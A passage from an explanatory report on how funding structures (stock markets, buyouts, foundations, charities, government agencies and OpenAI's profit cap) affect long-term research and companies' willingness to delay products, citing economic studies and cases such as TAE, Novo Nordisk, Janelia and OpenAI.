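TAE had raised more money than any fusion company except Commonwealth, but it too ran short. In December 2025 it agreed to merge with Trump Media, which runs President Trump's social network, Truth Social. TAE Technologies (2025) valued the all-stock deal at more than $6 billion. Trump Media agreed to provide up to $200 million in cash at signing and another $100 million once it filed the merger documents with the securities regulator. The second payment was an unusual tranche because it depended on a legal filing rather than progress in fusion.

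In October 2026 the Axios reporter Sara Fischer asked Trump Media's interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, whether his shareholders were bailing out TAE, which had raised doubts about its own ability to continue. In Trump Media's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026), McGurn disagreed and pointed to Trump Media's cash and bitcoin. If those holdings funded TAE, its research would depend partly on the price of bitcoin, which is unrelated to how well its reactor works.

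Trump Media's shareholders will vote on the merger with TAE on December 14, 2026, and the company expects to close the deal by the end of the year (Trump Media, 2026). Trump Media had planned to spin off Truth Social but dropped the plan in June (Dina, 2026). Each company's shareholders would own about half of the combined business, so TAE would depend partly on people who bought shares in a media company and may not want to wait for a power plant.

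### Patience or showmanship?

Milestones can protect long-term research if investors commit in advance to pay when they are met, just as employers must commit to their terms in Manso's model. A binding commitment also protects a company's funding in a bad year for the markets. General Fusion had to cut staff just as its new machine began to produce results. If its investors had owed it a payment for those results, it might not have needed a SPAC merger.

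A company short of money has to choose work that brings in the next payment. Suppose it can spend two years either on a striking demonstration or on making its components last longer. The demonstration gives it an 80 percent chance of raising enough to survive and, if it survives, a 20 percent chance of building a working plant. The component work gives it only a 40 percent chance of surviving, because investors will see little progress, but a 30 percent chance of building a plant if it does. The demonstration therefore leads to a plant 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and the component work 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3). Even a company whose only goal is a working plant should choose the demonstration, unless its funding is secure, in which case the component work gives it a better chance of building one (30 percent rather than 20).

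Helion's track record fits this worry better than the hopeful view. Before its 2026 funding round, its Polaris machine set a company temperature record of more than 150 million degrees and became the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel most fusion companies plan to use. These are real achievements, but a temperature record is weak evidence that a machine can make more electricity than it uses. Helion's leaders also acknowledge that they still have to solve key technical problems in the plant's design, according to GeekWire's *Helion hits $15.5B valuation with $465M in new cash*.

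How well milestones work depends mostly on what they measure and who checks them. A milestone for net electricity, or for parts that survive a year of operation, would reward work that a power plant needs. The Energy Department's program has an outside body confirm each result, which makes it harder to redefine a target after missing it. Helion never named the milestones tied to its $1.7 billion, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it met.

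## Do companies shielded from the stock market do longer research?

A fusion company has to persuade investors whenever it runs short of money. A listed company reports its earnings every quarter, and investors revise its share price every trading day. Many managers complain that this pressure makes them neglect research that would take years to pay off. Economists call this *myopia*, and have looked for it by comparing listed companies with private ones and by comparing listed companies with different kinds of owners.

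### How a rational market can make managers shortsighted

In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that a high share price and long-term investment go together. If managers cut valuable research to raise this year's profit, investors should notice and the share price should fall. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) showed that managers may make the cuts even if doing so never fools investors.

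In Stein's model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can secretly raise current earnings by giving up investments that would have earned more later. Investors expect this and mark down all reported earnings, so a company whose manager stopped doing it would look worse than it is. Every manager therefore keeps inflating earnings, although they would all be better off if nobody did.

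The damage depends on how much of their stock the managers expect to sell soon, π, which can also stand for the chance that a takeover forces them to sell. It also depends on the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts, α. If shareholders require a yearly return of *r*, the lowest return that managers will accept on a one-year investment is:

lowest acceptable return = (1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*) − 1

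Suppose *r* is 10 percent, α is 0.5 and π is 5 percent. Cutting an investment by $1 raises this year's earnings by $1 and the forecast for every later year by 50 cents, which adds $5 to the value of the shares. Managers who expect to sell 5 percent of their stock count 25 cents of that, so the cut is worth $1.25 to them. They therefore reject any investment that returns less than about 45 percent, although shareholders would gain from anything above 10 percent. If the managers never expected to sell, they would also accept anything above 10 percent.

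Jensen pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that if managers approve only projects with very high returns, prices will rise at each announcement even though the managers have turned down other good projects.

Stein reconciles his theory with the high share prices of young research companies that lose money by arguing that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so α is low. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the lowest acceptable return in the example from 45 to about 19 percent. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Moderna's two years as a listed company without a product are therefore weak evidence of how patient investors are once a company has something to sell.

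Managers are most likely to cut investments that outsiders cannot see. A company's accounts show a new factory and total research spending. A product withheld by choice is harder to judge, because investors, like donors, can rarely tell whether the company is being cautious or the product is faulty.

Stein uses the example of Analog Devices, a chip maker that invested in more than a dozen small technology companies in the early 1980s. Their losses did not reduce Analog's reported profit until a new accounting rule in 1985. Analog's yearly investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This is a single case, and Analog may have had other reasons for cutting back, but the new rule did not make the small companies worse investments.

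### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, what their company might do if it seemed about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Eighty percent said it would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent said it would change its accounting assumptions, which would have cost the business nothing.

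Executives in the survey also considered a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still exactly meet analysts' earnings forecasts, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss them by 10 cents a share. More generally, 78 percent said they would give up some value for smooth earnings, though most of these would give up only a little. Technology companies were more willing than others to delay a project (72 percent against 53 percent).

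Only about one in ten of the invited executives answered the survey, and their answers may differ from what they actually do. But they had little reason to exaggerate behavior that makes them look bad.

The survey is weaker evidence against the stock market in particular, because the 46 answers from private companies were much the same as those from listed ones. About 86 percent of the private companies would cut spending to meet a target, slightly more than among the listed companies. Private companies can still face pressure from lenders over their earnings, and one executive explained that his or her private company had to smooth its earnings to keep its bank from getting nervous.

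### Companies that listed and companies that nearly did

Comparing listed companies with private ones can mislead, because companies often list just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this by studying only companies that had applied to go public in the United States. Some completed the share offering and others withdrew it, often because the NASDAQ stock index fell in the two months after they applied. A short fall in the market should have little to do with the quality of a company's research over the next five years, so it influences which companies list in a roughly random way.

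An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a third of applicants are strong and always list, a third are average and list only in a good market, and a third are weak and always withdraw. If they all stayed private, their patents would score 120, 100 and 80 for quality, and listing lowers a company's score by 30 points. If good and bad markets are equally common, the companies that list average 83 and those that withdraw average 87, so listing looks almost harmless. But all applicants together average 80 in a good market and 90 in a bad one. The market changes the decision of only a third of applicants, so listing must lower their scores by 10 ÷ ⅓, or 30 points.

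Bernstein measured quality by how often later patents cited a company's patents. Going public reduced these citations by about 40 percent over five years and left the number of patents unchanged. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), put the fall at 50 percent, using 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew their plans to list between 1985 and 2003. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors at the newly listed companies were about 18 percent more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent.

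These companies also began to buy technology. Within five years, patents from acquired companies made up almost a third of their portfolios, and these were better than the patents they produced themselves. Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, concludes that listing need not harm innovation overall, because the companies acquired were mostly private and inventors who left could start new ones. But listing could still harm an organization whose purpose depends on keeping its own researchers together.

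Myopia is only one possible reason for the decline. Inventors may have become rich and lost interest, or the company may have used its new money to sell what it already had. Bernstein found some support for the myopia explanation, since quality fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. *Going Public*, a 2015 article in the Journal of Marketing Research, similarly predicts that listed companies will introduce more products but fewer breakthroughs.

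### Buyouts and large investors

In a leveraged buyout, a private equity fund buys a company using a lot of borrowed money. Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg (2010), in *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, studied 472 companies that went through such buyouts and had at least one patent. Patents from the buyout year or earlier averaged 1.99 citations in their first three years, while later patents averaged 2.49, or 25 percent more. The companies did not patent less, and their research did not become noticeably less fundamental, but it became more concentrated in the fields where each company was already strong.

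Lerner and colleagues had no chance variation like Bernstein's, so they could not rule out that the funds picked companies that were about to improve. They think this unlikely to explain much, because many of the companies were in older industries where patents mattered little to a buyer, and because most of the improvement came two or three years after the deal. A bigger problem for this section's question is that few of the companies had been listed. The most common deals were purchases of a division from a larger corporation, and purchases of listed companies were the rarest. *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts*, which studies purchases of listed companies, gives reasons to expect less innovation, since earlier research linked heavy debt with lower research spending and interest payments compete with research for cash.

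Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, studied 803 large American companies in the 1990s. When pension funds and other institutions owned 10 percentage points more of a company, its citation-weighted patent count was about 7 percent higher, or 188 instead of 176 for an average company.

Institutional shareholders might increase innovation in two ways. If managers are lazy, institutions might force them to innovate. If managers fear losing their jobs when a risky project fails through bad luck, institutions might protect them by finding out why it failed. If laziness were the problem, institutions should matter least where competition already keeps managers working hard, but they mattered most there. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profit when institutions owned more of the company, which again suggests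 that institutions protected them.

To test whether institutions simply buy shares in innovative companies, Aghion and colleagues looked at companies that joined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Joining leads many funds to buy a company's shares for reasons unrelated to its research, and innovation still rose. However, ownership by funds that roughly copy an index was not associated with innovation on its own.

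| Study | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Companies that listed and companies that withdrew | About 1,800 companies, 1985–2003 | 40% lower patent quality, same number |
| Lerner and colleagues | The same companies before and after a buyout | 472 companies, 1986–2005 | 25% more citations per patent, no clear change in number |
| Aghion and colleagues | Listed companies with more and fewer institutional owners | 803 companies, 1991–1999 | 7% more citation-weighted patents per 10 points of ownership |

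### Why all three results can be true

Bernstein's companies went from a few owners who knew them well to thousands who did not. The buyout companies gained one large owner with seats on the board. Aghion and colleagues compared only listed companies, so their result concerns which shareholders a listed company has and doesn't show whether listing itself does harm.

The important factor in each case seems to be whether somebody with power over the managers understands the research. An owner who has followed the work, unlike an outsider who sees only a fall in profit, can tell a bad manager from a good one whose experiment failed, and can keep the good one. Keeping that manager is close to Manso's advice to tolerate early failure. The need for an informed owner would also explain why index funds make no difference, since they have little reason to study any one company.

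These studies are indirect evidence about organizations that plan to withhold a product. They measure how useful later inventors found a company's patents, and a company can produce excellent patents while selling everything it makes. A buyout fund that improves a company's research may not want to delay a launch, because it needs to sell the company at a profit, usually within several years.

### Large companies stopped doing their own science

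*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that scientists at large American companies published fewer papers over time between 1980 and 2006, and not mainly because the companies became more secretive. The decline occurred in a range of industries, so the changes at Bell Labs after 1984 were part of a much wider trend.

The study points more to a decline in what companies gained from their own research than to impatient shareholders. Investors came to value a company's scientific research less, while they valued its patents as much as before. If they had disliked every distant payoff, they would probably have marked down patents too. Science remained useful to inventors, but the company that paid for it benefited less, perhaps because it could now buy the results from universities and small firms, as Bernstein's newly listed companies did. Shielding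 such a company from its shareholders would not necessarily bring its laboratory back, because even a patient owner has reason to buy a discovery if that costs less than making it.

### Extra votes age badly

In Stein's terms, dual-class shares reduce the chance of a forced sale. The evidence on them depends heavily on the age of the company.

*Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) studied American companies from 1971 to 2015 and found that young dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies with one class of share, and ran at least as efficiently. As the dual-class companies matured, their relative value declined, and they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) likewise found a premium at listing that later tended to disappear. The advantage in Ritter's figures,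 which covered only the first three years after listing, fits this pattern.

A founder's judgment may be worth protecting while the company is still building what the founder understands best, but the founder still holds the extra votes twenty years later, when the technology has changed. Some companies therefore adopt a *sunset clause*, which turns the extra votes into ordinary ones after a set period. This would suit most investors, but it is awkward for a company that has promised restraint, because a seven-year clause could remove the founders' protection just when the product starts to work. Anthropic's founder votes are too new to provide evidence on either problem.

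As with Ritter's figures, part of the early premium may reflect which companies can get such terms rather than the effect of the terms. And because the studies measure value and efficiency, a founder who gave up profit to avoid harming the public would look inefficient in them.

### An owner that cannot sell

Individual owners may sell their shares because of old age or divorce, but a foundation has no such reasons to sell. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of semaglutide, is the largest company controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all of the company's A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings. These shares represent about 24 percent of the capital but carry about 76 percent of the votes, because each has ten times the votes of a B share, the kind traded on the stock exchange. Including some B shares, the foundation has about 28 percent of the capital and,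 as Asianet Newsable reports, 77 percent of the votes.

With that majority, the foundation can choose every director whom the shareholders elect and defeat any merger that needs their approval. A hostile bidder could buy every share on the exchange and still not control the company, and the foundation's charter forbids it to sell the A shares. Harmful policies therefore cannot come about in the way Hart and Zingales describe, through small shareholders each accepting a high bid. The foundation does normally need other shareholders to agree to change the company's articles, because in Denmark this generally takes two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting as well as two-thirds of the votes.

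*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. Those owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

Foundation-owned companies may survive longer partly because founders usually hand over a business that has already succeeded. Low debt would also help a company survive under any owner. Research spending is even harder to interpret. The foundation-controlled companies Novo Nordisk, Lundbeck and LEO Pharma spend heavily on research, but so do drug companies with ordinary shareholders. A fair test would compare companies in the same industry, but Denmark has too few large ones to support a firm conclusion.

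### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

In Stein's formula, an owner that never sells has no reason to inflate this year's earnings. Such an owner can still lose patience with the company's managers. In 2025, while losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, with Mike Doustdar. Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive who chaired the company's controlling foundation, joined the board as an observer, according to Fortune (2025).

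That October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave. Deccan Herald attributed the departures to a disagreement with the foundation over strategy as the company tried to revive sales of Wegovy, its weight-loss version of semaglutide. Novo Nordisk said in a statement, reproduced in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), that its board had wanted to add a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation had wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The board gave way, citing the foundation's majority of the votes.

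The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own candidates the same day. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that on November 14 shareholders had elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and other new directors. Only five of the previous directors stayed, four of whom the employees had elected. The board had planned to renew itself gradually, but the foundation, as an owner, wanted faster change and got it in less than four weeks.

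Sørensen said he would stay for at most three years, and Novo Holdings named Lars Green to succeed him as its chair. Even so, the foundation's chair now also chaired the company's board, which left less distance between the owner and the managers it was supposed to oversee.

The foundation may have been right to act. A company that reacts too slowly to its competitors can lose the profits that pay for its research, and the foundation depends on those profits for its grants. But the 77 percent of the votes that would let it protect a delayed drug from impatient investors also let it hurry a company it thought was too slow. The other shareholders owned about 72 percent of the capital but could not have kept the old board even by all voting together.

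## Can charities and governments pay for research that sells nothing?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on a drug company's profits, so it cannot let the company go without sales for long. A charity with its own endowment or a government with tax revenue doesn't need sales. The best-known evidence on how scientists use such money comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy American medical charity.

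### Long funding and highly cited papers

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints leading biomedical scientists for five years at a time. They stay at their universities and may change the direction of their research. The first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review get about two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder, usually pays for a specific project for three to five years, and scientists whose projects fail may struggle to get a renewal.

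*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded in these two ways. HHMI's terms are close to those Manso recommends based on his model.

Because HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, comparing them with average NIH grantees would make its terms look better than they are. The economists instead compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from his or her earlier record, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. In a common version of this method, a prizewinner with an estimated chance *p* gets this weight:

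weight = *p*/(1 − *p*)

A prizewinner with a 50 percent chance of being appointed counts as one person, and one with a 10 percent chance counts as about a ninth of a person. The economists then compared how much each group changed. If appointees went from two highly cited papers to five, while the weighted prizewinners went from two to three, the economists would subtract the prizewinners' gain of one from the appointees' gain of three and estimate an effect of two extra papers.

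HHMI appointees published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more "flops", papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Their subjects also changed more, judging by their papers' keywords.

The economists see the flops as a sign that appointees took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to improve, flops should have become rarer. But total output and flops rose by about the same proportion, so flops stayed roughly the same share of all papers. The appointees' change in subjects is better evidence of risk-taking.

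HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show, and no weighting can correct for that. HHMI's scientists had more money as well as more time, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that Azoulay is unsure how well the model would scale beyond a small elite. The study shows that very good scientists can use long-term funding well, but ordinary scientists might do less with the same terms.

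### Janelia's fifteen-year plans

HHMI also runs its own laboratory, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which opened in 2006. Its founders borrowed several features of Bell Labs, including small groups, internal funding and high turnover, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. An undated Janelia leaflet lists an annual budget of $130 million and about 600 employees. At a 4 percent annual withdrawal rate, covering that budget would require an endowment of $3.25 billion.

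Rubin and O'Shea recall in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that HHMI's alternative to Janelia was to fund 60 more scientists at universities. Azoulay and colleagues studied HHMI-funded scientists at universities, so their results are not evidence that Janelia was the better choice.

New group leaders at Janelia get five years of funding and, if they pass a review, five more. After that they must leave, though they can compete to take HHMI funding with them to another institution. Those who fail the ten-year review get two years of transitional money, worth about $1.5 million. Senior leaders get seven years, renewable once. Janelia does not accept government grants, so its researchers don't have to satisfy an outside funder, but they also have none to fall back on if Janelia stops funding them.

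After 12 years, Rubin and O'Shea reported that Janelia tended to drift toward conventional research unless managers resisted. Successful groups wanted to continue their work, and scientists who would eventually need jobs elsewhere wanted individual credit. Janelia therefore decided to give each research area a 15-year term. If an area flourished, other funders would take it up, and if it had made no progress by then, Janelia should probably stop pursuing it.

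Janelia began one program under this plan in 2019, on how the brain produces thought, and another in 2022, on the physiology of cells. In June 2026 it announced that it would close both. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reports that six to eight rodent laboratories must also wind down. They have about three years to do so, and each gets $1 million to help it move. Janelia will concentrate on *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult, so researchers can watch its whole brain at work. The number of scientists working on the fish is likely to grow from about 10 to 100 or more, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*.

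Gerald Rubin, Janelia's head of biology and a coauthor of the 15-year plan, defended the closures to McMurray. He said that both programs had first-rate scientists, but that other institutions would have done the work if Janelia had not. One group leader said that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken". Four or five years had been enough to set up experiments but not to publish many of the papers the group leader would now need to find a job.

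Janelia faced Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem without a profit motive. Scientists gave up outside grants and quick papers because they expected long support. Janelia's leaders then judged that the money would do more good elsewhere, and they may have been right. The endowment kept impatient investors away, but the leaders still had residual control, and they had planned for 15 years without guaranteeing it by contract.

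### Nonprofits with an end date

A *focused research organization* (FRO) is a nonprofit that builds one tool or dataset for other scientists within a fixed budget and period. Convergent Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, has launched most of them. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time staff, a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and three to seven years to finish. An FRO's product may be valuable to a whole field but hard to sell, so venture capitalists have little reason to pay for it, and university laboratories usually lack the engineers to build it.

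The first FROs have produced useful things:

- EvE Bio released the largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins.
- E11 Bio used a new brain-mapping method on part of a mouse's hippocampus, according to MIT.
- The Parallel Squared Technology Institute found a way to analyze the proteins in about 27 times as many samples at once.
- The Lean FRO develops software that checks mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind used Lean when its AI reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

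Most accounts of these results come from founders and supporters, who sometimes overstate what was achieved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes the protein result as a 27-fold cut in cost. Marblestone and colleagues instead describe it as an increase in the number of samples, and list a hundredfold cut in cost as a goal. Lean also existed for years before the FRO took over its development.

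Convergent began with fixed numerical milestones but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Its teams now keep a long-term goal, revise their nearer targets several times a year, and set points at which they will abandon the project if its premise turns out to be wrong. A change of target is less suspicious at an FRO than at a fusion company, where it may mislead investors who hope to sell their shares at a profit. This is because an FRO's donors have no shares to sell and Convergent sits on the FRO's board, though donors still have to trust Convergent's judgment.

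Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget for each focused research organization (FRO) as possible at the start, because raising more money halfway through is difficult. It also asks each FRO to plan from the beginning for when the money runs out, when the work may pass to a permanent charity, a government body or a company. An FRO is a good way to fund an unfinished product but a poor way to withhold a finished one, because its founders promise to spread the tool widely and the staff who might argue for caution will soon move to other jobs.

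The model has also spread to Britain, where Convergent Research and ARIA (2026) announced two FROs in April, one for mapping connections in living brains and the other for ecological data.

### Managers who have to leave

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is Britain's version of DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers, usually for three to five years, who choose a problem and pay companies and universities to work on it. Managers who will soon leave have less reason to keep a failing project alive, but a promising project may lose its main supporter when its manager goes.

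DARPA can also fund technology that nobody will sell. It paid for early stealth aircraft in the 1970s. The F-117 followed, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988, about five years after it entered service. A government can keep a product hidden more easily when it is the only intended customer and can imprison people who reveal the product.

Britain opened ARIA in 2023 with an initial £800 million and short terms for its program directors. The law that created the agency bars ministers for ten years from using their power to dissolve it. This is an unusually clear commitment to patience, but the law does not guarantee a budget, and Parliament could repeal it.

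In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced X-Labs, a program that will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed giving 25 such laboratories $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. The NSF kept the yearly sums but not the seven-year guarantee. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes how the NSF will pay the teams.

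| Stage | Length | Funding for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9 months | Up to $1.5 million in total |
| First research phase | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year |

NSF decides after each stage whether an X-Labs team may continue. The milestones will be in a contract that NSF can modify as the work proceeds. At the highest rate, a team would receive $150 million over three years, so the program could afford only ten teams at that rate. In December NSF named seven teams for the planning stage, including one from Convergent and one at MIT. NSF wants X-Labs to turn prototypes into platforms that private investors will pay to develop, so a team that planned to withhold its product would be a poor fit for the program.

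Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, is a prominent skeptic. In an essay summarized by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative but warns that institutes with block funding create their own hierarchies and patronage. With grants, scientists can change employers and apply to several funders, and universities can train graduate students. The Janelia researchers who lost their program had less of that protection. The Federation of American Scientists replies that X-Labs is an experiment that takes only about 2 percent of the NSF's research budget.

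Public money also depends on politics. Congress sets the NSF's budget every year, so a ten-year program may have to keep its funding through ten budgets and at least two presidential elections. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Senior research officers at dozens of American universities said in February that their awards were down substantially, according to Scientific American's *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear*.

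### A charity that sold its royalties

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity, paid for drug research that companies considered too risky. Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, had attracted little investment because it affects few people. Around 2000 the foundation began funding Aurora Biosciences, a small company that Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought the following year. The foundation eventually contributed about $150 million in return for royalties on any drugs that resulted.

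In 2012 the FDA approved Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the cause of cystic fibrosis rather than its symptoms. It initially suited only about 4 percent of patients, but later Vertex drugs could treat most of them. In 2014 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold its royalties to an investment company, Royalty Pharma, for $3.3 billion. In 2020 it sold a remaining interest for another $575 million and could receive up to $75 million more.

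The 2014 sale alone returned 22 times what the foundation had paid. If ten years passed between the average payment and the sale, the return was about 36 percent a year. Other charities are unlikely to do as well. If a charity funded drugs on the same terms and only 8 percent of them succeeded, it would spend about $1.9 billion for each $3.3 billion sale and earn less than 6 percent a year.

Kalydeco cost about $294,000 a year when it went on sale. Critics, including doctors who treated the disease, objected that donations had helped develop a drug that patients and insurers would struggle to afford. They also saw a conflict of interest, since higher prices meant higher royalties for a charity that was supposed to represent patients. The foundation answered that Vertex set the price and that the proceeds would pay for more research. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the foundation had bought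 a share of the revenue but left the residual right to set prices with Vertex. A charity that wants a say over prices or release dates has to bargain for it while the company still needs its money.

### What they cannot afford

The foundation's $150 million could not have paid for late-stage trials of several drugs, and Vertex covered most of that cost. By DiMasi's estimate, the entire X-Labs budget is roughly what companies spend per approved drug. Governments fund some long trials, such as the 18-year prostate cancer trial, but rarely pay to bring a new drug all the way to market.

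Charities and governments are even less able to fund large AI models. The ten-year X-Labs budget is about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power.

Charities also struggle to match what companies pay. Marblestone and colleagues say recruiting has gone well overall, but FROs must work hard to compete with large technology companies for some senior staff. An FRO with $35 million, 20 staff and five years has $350,000 a year per person to cover pay, equipment and rent. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, twice the budget of a large FRO. Researchers who own no shares have less reason to push for a launch, but a charity may lose them to a company that will launch anyway. OpenAI began as a pure charity and took on investors in 2019, when it needed more money for computing and staff than donors would give.

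## Did OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control protect it from commercial pressure?

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges when they set it up as a charity in December 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, so the donations would have paid for little more than one such model. OpenAI turned to investors instead, and tried to limit their pressure for quick returns by capping what they could earn and giving them no vote on who its directors were.

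### From charity to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI, a charity, created a company that could accept investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and agreed in 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion more. The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the charity's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

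In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the charity would fund projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after both intervened. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation.

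| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024, not adopted | PBC since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Full control of the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

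Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes OpenAI's final structure as much better than the proposed one but weaker than the one it replaced. The statement was written by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates who had campaigned against the plan.

### What a hundredfold cap changes

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity:

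payout = the smaller of (value of the stake) and (100 × investment)

A stake has to grow by 58 percent a year to reach the cap in ten years. Until it does, the investor keeps every extra dollar and has the same reason to want revenue as any other shareholder.

The cap does make a difference when an investor is choosing between a safe plan and a gamble with an enormous prize. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly make the $10 million stake worth $800 million, while a hasty one has a 20 percent chance of making it worth $5 billion and otherwise leaves nothing. Without a cap, the hasty plan is worth $1 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the hasty plan is worth only $200 million on average and the investor prefers the cautious one. But if all the outcomes are ten times smaller, the cap never applies. The investor then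 prefers the hasty plan again, because a 20 percent chance of $500 million is worth $100 million on average and the cautious plan is worth $80 million.

Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That was about ten times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed. OpenAI had said in 2019 that later investors would probably get lower caps, but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how close Microsoft was to its cap. According to press reports from 2023, OpenAI had also arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would become 619-fold after ten years.

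The cap also didn't reduce the amount of money OpenAI needed. A company that must persuade new investors every year or two needs to show them growing sales, even if its earlier investors' returns are capped.

When OpenAI removed its profit caps, its nonprofit gave up its claim to the largest profits in exchange for a bigger share of ordinary ones. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and staff to a total of *M*. Ignoring its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received everything the company paid out above *M*, and it now receives 26 percent of all payouts. The old terms would have been better for it if total payouts exceeded *M*/0.74. If *M* were $1 trillion, the threshold would be about $1.35 trillion.

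In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, defends the exchange by arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation will have for charitable work, starting with $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed. The foundation's 26 percent stake already gives it one, because a delay that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would reduce the stake's value by $2.6 billion. The directors may be reluctant to lose that money even though they cannot keep it themselves.

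### The delays OpenAI did make

OpenAI has held back several models, most of them briefly.

| Model | Length of delay | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months, February to November 2019 | People might use it to produce fake news and spam |
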